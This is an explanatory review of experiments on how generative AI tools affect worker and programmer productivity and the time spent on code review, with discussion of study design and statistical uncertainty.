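Workers at one company tend to be similar because the company selected them for the same job. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 instead of studying a single company's workers. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course or degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

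In the experiment, which ran in late 2025, participants answered an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café. They had to work out the cause from a report containing text, a chart and a table, and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Immediately afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the cause again and answer two multiple-choice questions.

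The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. Zero is the average score of the less educated people who never had AI.

| Group | Task, no AI | Task, with AI | Follow-up, never had AI | Follow-up, had AI for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.17 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

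AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on the task. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The gap narrowed by a similar amount for the content of the answers and for the quality of the writing, so AI did more than polish the prose. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers and might have favoured text written by AI. But two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their scores had a correlation above 0.9 with the model's.

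In the follow-up, people who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated did slightly better. The gap between the education groups was a third smaller, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect on the task itself. The improvement appeared only on the open question about the cause of the problem, which participants could have answered by remembering the AI's explanation. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling this learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

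### What could make the gap narrow

One possible explanation is that AI passes on the methods of the best workers. The developers of the customer-support tool trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Weak workers would then see better methods than their own, while the best would mostly see what they already do. After the tool arrived, the wording of the weakest and strongest workers became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The weaker workers' wording changed more. But their wording could also have become more alike if everyone simply sent the same suggested replies.

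Software failures, which cut off suggestions for minutes or hours at a time, provided a better test of whether workers had learned from the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers still finished chats faster during failures than before they first had the tool, and that the improvement grew with months of use. The improvement appeared among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them, which suggests learning. The estimates are noisy, though, and chats were 15–25% shorter during failures, compared with 10–15% when the tool was working. A tool that helps should not save more time when it is off, so the chats during failures may have been easier. The researchers also did not compare weak and strong workers during failures, so the test can't show that learning narrowed the gap between them.

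Another possibility is a ceiling on the grading scale. If a strong worker already scores 9 out of 10, AI can add at most one point, however much it improves the work. This can't explain the result in customer support, where the number of issues resolved per hour has no fixed maximum. It is also unlikely to explain the result for the consultants, who averaged less than 6 out of 10 even with AI. Among people given AI in the Argentine experiment, 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10, so the scale may have hidden a little of the more educated group's gain. But an independent researcher rescored the answers by comparing them in pairs, a method with no top mark, and the gap still narrowed.

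Copying could also narrow the gap, as delegation does in the simplest economic model. Noy and Zhang conclude in the abstract of their working paper that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort instead of complementing skill, and shifted work from drafting towards generating ideas and editing. Cruces and colleagues found from chat records that 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its text into their answer in full, and that the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

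Copying the assistant's output was enough for a good mark. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent little time on the task scored 1.97 and those who spent longer scored 1.88, a difference that could be chance. In the follow-up without AI, the quicker group scored 0.07 and the slower group 0.73. People chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious or able to begin with, although allowing for education, age and work experience made little difference. Two people can evidently hand in equally good work but understand it to very different degrees, which a colleague would soon notice on asking them to explain or change it.

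| Study | Room at the top of the scale | Test without AI after using it | Test results compared by skill or education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | No fixed maximum | During software failures | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Average below 6 out of 10 with AI | None | No |
| Cruces and colleagues | 13% and 21% near the top mark | Immediately afterwards | Yes |

The Argentine experiment provides the best evidence of these studies for choosing between the explanations. It nearly rules out a ceiling effect and suggests that copying explains much of the weaker workers' larger gains. But it can't test whether AI passes on experts' methods, because it used a general model not trained on good answers to these problems. Only the customer-support study provides evidence on that, and its evidence for learning is suggestive. Copying and learning experts' methods may both be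 correct explanations, each for a different kind of tool.

### Skill at using the AI

How people used the AI mattered too, so copying doesn't fully explain the results. In the Argentine experiment, differences in use accounted for almost half the variation in scores among those who used the assistant. More educated people sent about as many messages as less educated people, but they gave more detailed instructions and more often worked through the problem in an organised way. These differences may explain why the gap didn't close completely.

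In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) argue that this skill matters more than ordinary academic ability. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The students then took a multiple-choice exam with one page of notes. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average, and the others scored 48%.

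The ability to ask ChatGPT good questions, check its answers and refine them predicted which students gained most from it, but university grades and scores on an earlier test did not. Students who knew little about the subject gained most if they had this ability, and much less if they lacked it. Giving beginners a list of topics in a sensible order raised their average from 38% to 45% and made their scores less uneven, though the evidence for the higher average is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

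These findings need more support. Anand and Idan say that students rated their own skill with AI, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour, and they describe no test of it. A sample of 179 is also too small to show that grades don't matter. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine from the group with it, so those who finished in each group may have differed in motivation. The exam also measured what students had learned, whereas the other studies mainly measured the work people produced with AI, so grades could matter for that work even if they don't affect learning.

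The idea is still plausible, and it would help explain the Kenyan result. It would also make it harder for a company to predict who will benefit, because a manager can look up someone's experience or past output but probably has no record of how well they check an AI's answers.

### Who uses AI when nobody hands it out

Most of these studies gave people the tool and encouraged them to use it. Almost 98% of the consultants given GPT-4 used it at least once, as did 84% of the Argentines given the assistant. Use is less uniform when people decide for themselves. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of Danish workers to official records and found that ChatGPT users had earned slightly more than other workers before ChatGPT existed. Many non-users reported that their employer restricted its use or that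 they needed training. Imas and Shukla cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff.

How much this matters depends on how much the two groups differ in their use of AI. In the Argentine experiment, access to AI raised scores by 1.24 for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. If each group's gain is proportional to the share of its members who use AI, the gap in scores stops narrowing when the less educated use it at about two thirds of the rate of the more educated. At half the rate, the gap would widen. This calculation assumes that people who choose to use AI gain as much as those in the experiment, but they may gain more.

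Stronger workers don't always adopt AI first. Imas and Shukla report that each additional year of experience made the Danish workers 0.6 percentage points less likely to use ChatGPT. In customer support, workers with more than a year in the job initially followed 30% of the tool's suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. That difference disappeared within five months. Unequal adoption could therefore widen the gap between high and low earners while narrowing the gap between experienced and new workers.

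### The time of the person who checks

The experiments with writers, consultants and the Argentine participants measured the quality of finished work, but none measured the time a colleague would spend checking it. Three paid graders assessed each of the consultants' answers, with no time limit. In a consulting firm, a manager would have to read the additional work and find the persuasive mistakes.

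The customer-support study comes closest to measuring the effect on senior colleagues. Before the tool arrived, customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and this share fell by almost a quarter. Workers also handled about 15% more chats per hour, which implies roughly 13% fewer such requests per hour of support work (0.76 × 1.15 ≈ 0.87). This meets Ide and Talamàs's condition for AI to relieve the expert. The share of chats with such requests also appeared to fall more for less skilled and less experienced workers, though these estimates are noisy.

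The figures count customers' requests for a manager, not the calls managers took or how long those calls lasted. Managers also coached each worker once a week, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure whether this took more or less time with the AI. One manager told them that some support centres had begun asking their best workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, a new demand on the people who gained least from the tool. Customers with unsolved problems will usually complain, so managers, unlike code reviewers, don't need to read everything to find the failures.

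## Experiments with programmers, from novices to experts

Code either passes a set of tests or fails them, so researchers can time programmers without asking anyone to grade the result. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues did this in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, they hired 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and let everyone search the internet. The clock stopped when the code first passed all 12 automatic tests, and those who finished faster earned more.

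Programmers with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%. These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The task also suited Copilot because it was short and self-contained, and Copilot was trained on public code from GitHub, which probably included many similar programs.

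Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. Each extra year of experience was associated with saving about eight fewer minutes, but a pattern that strong would appear about 6% of the time even if experience made no difference. There was stronger evidence that people who programmed for more hours a day gained more, and these people are not really novices. Peng and colleagues looked at eight characteristics in a group of 70, so none of these patterns is firmly established.

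### Three company experiments

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments on developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each chose at random which developers would get Copilot first. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26.08% more tasks a week, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

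| Company | Developers | Experiment | Increase in pull requests | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% | 13 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | 18% | 19 | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | 54% | 43 | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | 26% | 10 | 6% to 46% |

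The estimate is imprecise even with nearly five thousand developers, partly because their output varies so much and partly because many of them didn't use Copilot. At Microsoft, a developer made no pull requests in about 63% of weeks. In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment, developers with access to Copilot made 3.9% more pull requests than the others, with a standard error of 3.8. Most of those with access had yet to start using it, so the researchers scaled the figure up to estimate the effect on those who had, which gives 22% with a standard error of 22. Their main analysis is more precise because it adds later months and gives more weight to periods when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

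Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect in that experiment was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

The standard error matters even more when comparing juniors with seniors. If researchers split a sample into equal halves, the difference between the halves has about twice the standard error of the overall average. A standard error of 10.3 points for the average therefore implies about 21 for the difference, so the gains of juniors and seniors would have to differ by about 40 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Cui and colleagues had even less data for this comparison, because they knew developers' seniority only at Microsoft.

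| Comparison at Microsoft | Gain of the first group | Gain of the second group | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter against longer time at the company | 39% | 13% | 21% |
| Junior against senior level | 40% | 7% | 13% |
| Lower against higher previous output | 33% | 24% | 65% |

Other versions of the analysis show a clearer gap. When Cui and colleagues compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it, pull requests rose by 15% among shorter-serving developers and fell by 5% among longer-serving ones. Chance would very rarely produce that difference. Shorter-serving developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot (82% against 72% by the end), which explains some of the gap, but lower adoption could only have shrunk a gain among longer-serving developers, not turned it into a loss. Newer and more junior developers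 do better in every version, but the size of their advantage, and whether longer-serving and more senior developers gained anything, depend on the method.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is less careful in describing the findings of Cui and colleagues. It reports that the gain was concentrated in juniors and that seniors who knew their code sped up little or not at all, but Cui and colleagues didn't measure how well anyone knew the code.

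In Microsoft's review records, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about a tenth. Comments per pull request rose by 23% and the time to merge fell by 7%, but the standard errors were 28 and 25 points, so review could have become either lighter or heavier. At Accenture, developers compiled their code almost twice as often and a smaller share of the attempts succeeded, perhaps because they were compiling to test suggestions they had accepted.

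### Experienced developers on their own projects

By 2025, AI tools could do much more than complete a line of code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had less obvious need of help, as they had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

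The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, and used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted their finished work as a pull request, usually to another developer for review, and reported how many hours they had worked before and after review.

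Measured productivity is harder to inflate when researchers time tasks chosen in advance than when they count pull requests. A developer with AI might split the same work into more pull requests, or write longer code that does nothing extra, and appear more productive.

Of the 246 tasks, those on which the researchers allowed AI took 19% longer than the rest, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and without a correction for this the difference would have been 34%. On the tasks with screen recordings, the length of the recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the hours developers reported, which suggests that misreporting doesn't explain the result.

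### What developers believed about their speed

The developers hadn't noticed the slowdown. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they had expected on average to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed 80, but the true figure was 119. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting about 61 or 62 minutes.

The developers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. Their predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, probably because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

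People can also underestimate the benefit. Peng and colleagues' participants estimated their productivity gain at 35% on average, although finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working more than twice as fast. The average estimate was the same among people who had only watched a one-minute video of Copilot, so using the tool seems to have taught the others little about its effect.

In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. These estimates are of value rather than speed, and most respondents had not been in the trial. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they knew about the gap the trial had found between believed and measured speed.

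### Why AI slowed them down

The developers were free not to use the AI. In the simplest economic model, people delegate a task only when the AI would do it better, so access to the AI could not have made the developers worse off. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers used the AI too much because they overestimated it. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including this one.

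Unreliable output is another factor. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often read, tested or altered code before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, all said they had to modify it, and 56% often made major changes.

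Screen recordings show that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. On the task that took 119 minutes, that would be about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. Together these come close to the extra 19 minutes, but they can't fully explain it, because developers with AI also spent time writing prompts, were idle somewhat more, and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

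The other three explanations concern the developers' knowledge and the projects. AI slowed developers down more on familiar kinds of task. It helped with unfamiliar ones, and a developer who was new to one common programming tool thought AI had saved three hours. Developers also said AI worked badly on large, complicated code and lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

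For ten explanations the evidence was unclear, including these:

| Possible explanation | What Becker and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Developers used AI more than usual because of the experiment | Some said so, with no clear effect on the slowdown |
| AI led them to do more than the task required | 47% more lines of code for the expected hours, possibly by chance, but a smaller slowdown among those who reported doing more |
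| AI was slower but less tiring | Mixed reports, though 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| Developers submitted worse code and had to fix it after review | 15 minutes of work after review with AI and 9 without, possibly by chance |
| They had too little practice with the tools | No clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor |

One developer with more than 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI, which could have meant that the others needed more practice. After publication, a second developer corrected their recorded practice time to more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and counting both brings the estimated benefit for heavy users to about zero.

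The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including an unfamiliar editor, cheating, unfinished tasks and outdated AI models. They warn that they had too little data to test so many explanations properly. A sample of sixteen developers is too small to show reliably which kinds of people or tasks AI slows down most.

These developers seem to have done most of the checking themselves instead of leaving it to reviewers, as the junior in the earlier example could do by reading each change before submitting it. All of them said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and the researchers saw no obvious drop in quality with AI. The checking may have slowed the developers down, but the trial did not measure whether it saved their reviewers time.

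### The follow-up in 2026

The 19% slowdown can't be assumed to hold for the agents of late 2026. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent they used had limited abilities and worked interactively, with the developer guiding it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the estimate for the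 returning developers is far from the slowdown found in the first trial.

The researchers consider even these estimates unreliable, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

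Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 26%, but if the developer submitted only the first six to the experiment, the measured saving would be 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others lost track of their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Becker and colleagues conclude that the true speedup is probably larger than their estimate, but that their data are only weak evidence of how much larger.

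A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits that conclusion. It estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those where developers had predicted a substantial benefit from AI. If developers can tell roughly where AI will help, the tasks they held back from the experiment would probably have shown above-average gains.

METR has since given all participants in a study the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This small pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.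 Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a larger trial outside programming, in which researchers with access to an agent started 14% more projects but did not submit more papers within six months.

### Do novices gain and experts lose?

The trials with the largest gain and the clearest loss differed in almost everything, including the participants' skill, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI helps novices and slows experts down. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) nonetheless offers that pattern as an example of how an average can hide differences between people.

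| Trial | Participants and code | Tool | Outcome | Had a colleague reviewed the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers writing a small new program | Copilot, 2022 | Minutes until the code passed the tests | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Employees doing their normal work | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Commits, builds and pull requests | Not for commits and builds |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Veterans working on their own large projects | Cursor, early 2025 | Author's hours, including changes after review | Usually |

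The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial had six years of experience on average, so they were not beginners either. An expert writing the same web server might have saved as much time. A novice working on METR's tasks might have taken even longer with AI than the veterans, or submitted code that a maintainer had to repair. None of the trials tested experts on the web server or novices on METR's tasks.

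The outcomes aren't interchangeable either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, and a typical study used five. The 71 minutes taken to pass the tests don't include the time someone else would need to understand the code, and reviewers on a project with strict standards might have sent it back. The 26% rise in pull requests at the three companies is closer to a measure of finished work, but it doesn't include the time colleagues spent reviewing the extra ones.

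Comparisons of people within one experiment are better evidence, but they only weakly support the claim that AI helps novices most. Less experienced people gained more in Peng and colleagues' experiment and at Microsoft, though chance could explain the difference in Peng and colleagues' experiment and in the main analysis at Microsoft. Other findings conflict. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites one study in which programming experience increased the benefit of AI, one in which it made no significant difference and one in which AI hindered experts.

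METR's first trial included only experienced developers, but it compared their performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. AI slowed them down more on the familiar ones. This suggests that AI's effect may depend on how well a person knows the task rather than on seniority. If so, a junior developer who has maintained one small part of a program for three years could gain little from using AI there.

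Even that explanation does not fit the second trial neatly. Its new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones where AI should have helped more, yet their estimated speedup was smaller than that of the developers returning from the first trial. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true order could be the reverse. But the latest estimate shows a speedup for the returning developers, whom AI had slowed down in early 2025, so the claim that AI slows experts down was already doubtful by early 2026.

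*Echoes of AI* (2025) is unusual in measuring how AI assistance affects the next developer to work on the code. One developer wrote code with or without an assistant, and another later changed it. Among regular AI users, the assistant cut the first developer's time by roughly 60%. The second developer took about 13% less time on code written with AI, but the plausible range ran from 46% less to 33% more. The first developer's skill had no clear effect on the second developer's time either. Changing code differs from reviewing it, but both require understanding what another person, or an AI, has written.

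## Trials of AI tools that help the reviewer

AI tools can also help reviewers, who spend time working out what a change is for, finding the risky parts and writing comments. Software can now attempt all of these tasks. If the tools worked well enough, they could save senior developers the time that colleagues' AI-written code takes up.

A trial can measure the benefit of an AI review tool by hours spent reviewing, elapsed time or defects missed, and one can improve without the others. A bot that comments within a minute can shorten the wait for a first response without saving the reviewer any work. A reviewer who trusts the bot and skims the code spends less time reviewing but may miss more defects.

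### What the tools do

The simplest tools summarise a change. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that posts a summary on each pull request, with an estimate of how long the review should take. Like most such tools, it also comments on particular lines, pointing out security holes, likely errors or code that doesn't match the written requirements. Other tools draft the code that would settle a reviewer's comment, or rank the parts of a change by risk so that the reviewer can start with the riskiest. The most ambitious tools let simple changes through without a colleague reading them.

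How much an AI tool helps the reviewer depends largely on who deals with its output. If a bot comments as soon as the author submits the code, the author can fix the faults before the reviewer sees it. But if the author doesn't act on the comments, the reviewer has to read them as well as the code.

### Hours spent reviewing

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors, and had 29 developers review them, for 72 reviews in total. Developers started each review with no assistance, with a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, or with a complete and correct list of the planted faults, which the researchers passed off as AI output.

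| Starting point | Mean time | Median time | Planted faults in the final review | Different lines commented on, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 minutes | 37 minutes | 50% (median) | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 56 minutes | 42 minutes | 50% (median) | 371 |
| Complete list of planted faults | 57 minutes | 50 minutes | Usually 100% | 407 |

Reviews took longer with either kind of help, though the experiment was so small that the difference could be chance. The complete list is more useful for judging later tools because it contained no false alarms. Developers still had to read each comment, find the place in the code and check that the comment was right. But they reported about twice as many planted faults and took at most a quarter of an hour longer, so a much better tool could be worth having even if it saved the reviewer no time. The programs were only 75 to 528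 lines long and probably new to the developers. Someone who knows the code might check the comments faster.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes a far larger test at Google. In July 2023, the company gave about half of its developers, chosen at random, a tool that comments on breaches of its coding guidelines. The researchers found no significant change in how long reviews took, how long developers actively worked on them or how many rounds they needed. The tool commented on only about 4% of changed files, so even very helpful comments would barely have changed the averages.

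At Meta, an AI tool slowed reviewers down. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested software that takes a reviewer's comment and drafts the code to resolve it, which should save the code's author work. Their first randomised trial, in October and November 2024, compared reviews with drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o to reviews without them. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at changes when they could see the drafts (the paper's text gives 5.5%). For someone who reviews five hours a week, 6.7% is about 20 minutes. Changes also spent 5.5% longer in review. Engineers said they felt compelled to check the AI's code before approving a change.

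In a second trial, the review page hid the drafts until the reviewer opened them, and the slowdown disappeared. Reviewers took 1.2% longer than without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors still used the drafts for about one in ten of the comments that called for a code change. This may have saved them some typing, but the total time from submission to closure, which includes their rework, didn't fall in either trial.

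These tools ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and reviewers may do better with current ones. The only hint so far, from the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, is discouraging. People who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews.

### How false alarms use up the savings

Someone has to check every AI comment, including the wrong ones. Suppose checking takes two minutes, and a correct comment saves the reviewer three minutes of finding the same problem and writing it up. If three comments out of four are correct, they save nine minutes and checking all four costs eight, so the reviewer gains one minute. If only two are correct, the reviewer loses two minutes. The tool saves time only when

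share of correct comments > checking time / time saved by a correct comment,

which in this example means more than two thirds. A comment on something the reviewer would never have raised saves no time at all, even if it improves the code.

Real tools have often been near or below such a threshold. Only 54% of the comments that Google's early volunteers rated got a positive rating. Some of the rest were wrong, and others were right but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. The researchers reached their target of 80% by switching off the guidelines that produced the most useless comments and rewriting the explanations of others. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that expert developers at the telecoms company also found some comments irrelevant, too wordy or completely incorrect.

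Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a GPT-4 review bot at Beko, a home appliance maker. Pull request authors marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. The bot posted an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, so developers read and rejected about one per pull request. One developer complained that the bot reviewed the code again after every fix and that the later comments were mostly redundant.

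The 73.8% may be too high. Beko required authors to label the comments, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "resolved" for suggestions they hadn't followed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites the Beko figure and points out that closing a comment thread doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. Google's researchers checked their own tool and found that in half of the cases they examined, the problem the AI had flagged no longer appeared in the merged code. But when they read 40 of those cases, they found that the author had fixed the problem in only 80% of them, which brings the share of comments resolved down to about 40%.

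### Elapsed time

Cihan and colleagues compared 2,767 pull requests from before Beko started using the bot with 1,568 from after. The later pull requests took 42% longer to close, but the result differed greatly between the three projects.

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
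| E-commerce portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The delay may come from authors fixing real faults, which would make it worthwhile. It may also have nothing to do with the bot, since the study had no comparison group and much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The management platform was the exception, with pull requests closing in half the time and human comments falling by almost 80%. Either the bot caught what people used to catch or people stopped looking so carefully, and the records don't show which.

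The most favourable results come from tests of DeputyDev by Tata 1mg, the Indian health company that built it and sells it to other companies. In July and August 2024, Khare and colleagues divided the pull requests of more than 200 engineers into three groups and let DeputyDev comment on those in one group.

| Group | Pull requests | Mean review time | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With DeputyDev | 239 | 198 hours | 25 minutes |
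| Without it, first group | 244 | 240 hours | 46 minutes |
| Without it, second group | 238 | 278 hours | 47 minutes |

The mean time per pull request was 17% lower with DeputyDev than in one comparison group and 29% lower than in the other. The 23.09% reduction quoted in the company's later study is the average of these two figures. But the two comparison groups, neither of which had the tool, differed from each other by 16%, so chance could explain much of the reduction. Half of all pull requests took less than an hour, so a few extremely slow ones evidently dominate the means.

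The medians are better evidence. They were nearly the same in the two comparison groups, and reviews with DeputyDev took almost half as long. Khare and colleagues attribute the saving, about 20 minutes of elapsed time, largely to the author getting feedback at once instead of waiting for a person to start. They didn't measure reviewers' working hours or the defects that reviewers missed. If the same reviewers handled all three groups, they may have picked up the pull requests with AI comments first and left the others waiting longer. The analysis left out the largest quarter of pull requests, although reviewers most need help with large changes.

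*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) followed 300 engineers at the same company for a year. Average review time fell from 128.8 hours in the first six months to 90.5 in the second, a drop of 30%. However, DeputyDev was already reviewing code throughout the first six months. In March 2025, the engineers also got an AI tool for writing code, alongside what the paper calls "process optimization interventions". This result has no comparison group, and the paper gives the same figures for the 30 heaviest users, so it's unclear whom they describe. The figures can't show that AI review caused the improvement. But review got faster while the company shipped 28% more code, which is evidence against the idea that AI-written code always slows review.

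Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring developers' work, tested a review bot called Bugbot on 18 of its own engineers in 2025. They submitted an average of 11.4 pull requests each in the 43 working days before they got the bot and 23.9 in the 43 working days after. The average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. If those averages are right, each engineer's total fell from about 17,000 lines to 6,400, so they were splitting their work into smaller pieces rather than producing more code. Smaller changes are easier to review, and this may be the real benefit. But the two average sizes are hard to rely on, because Jellyfish gives the same figures for a different comparison, between users and non-users in early 2026.

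In that later comparison, the 18 Bugbot users got a first review in 12 minutes, counting bot reviews, compared with 36 minutes for 54 colleagues without it. Yet the users' pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours from start to finish, compared with 5.5 hours for the others. The users also had more pull requests, which Jellyfish suspects were competing for human reviewers' attention. The engineers weren't assigned to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups could be responsible. Still, a company that tracked only the time to first review would have thought its queue was getting shorter.

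### Where reviewers look

An AI's comments can also change which defects people notice. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews submitted final reviews that identified about half of the faults, no more than those of developers who worked without AI. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised but found few additional planted faults themselves. Together they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the group without AI.

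Starting from ChatGPT's review led developers to report about four more issues per review, but mostly minor ones. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated ChatGPT's additional points at 1.6 and the planted faults at 2.2. One serious fault that ChatGPT missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. A reviewer busy with ten smaller points could easily miss it too. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers consult the AI only after reading the code themselves, which would reduce the bias but save no time.

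The effect on attention depends on what the AI tends to comment on. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, sorted 2,000 human and 2,000 AI comments at Meta by subject:

| Subject | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44% | 26% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19% | 23% |
| Security | 19% | 2% |
| Best practices and standards | 7% | 31% |
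| Performance | 7% | 3% |
| Design | 4% | 16% |

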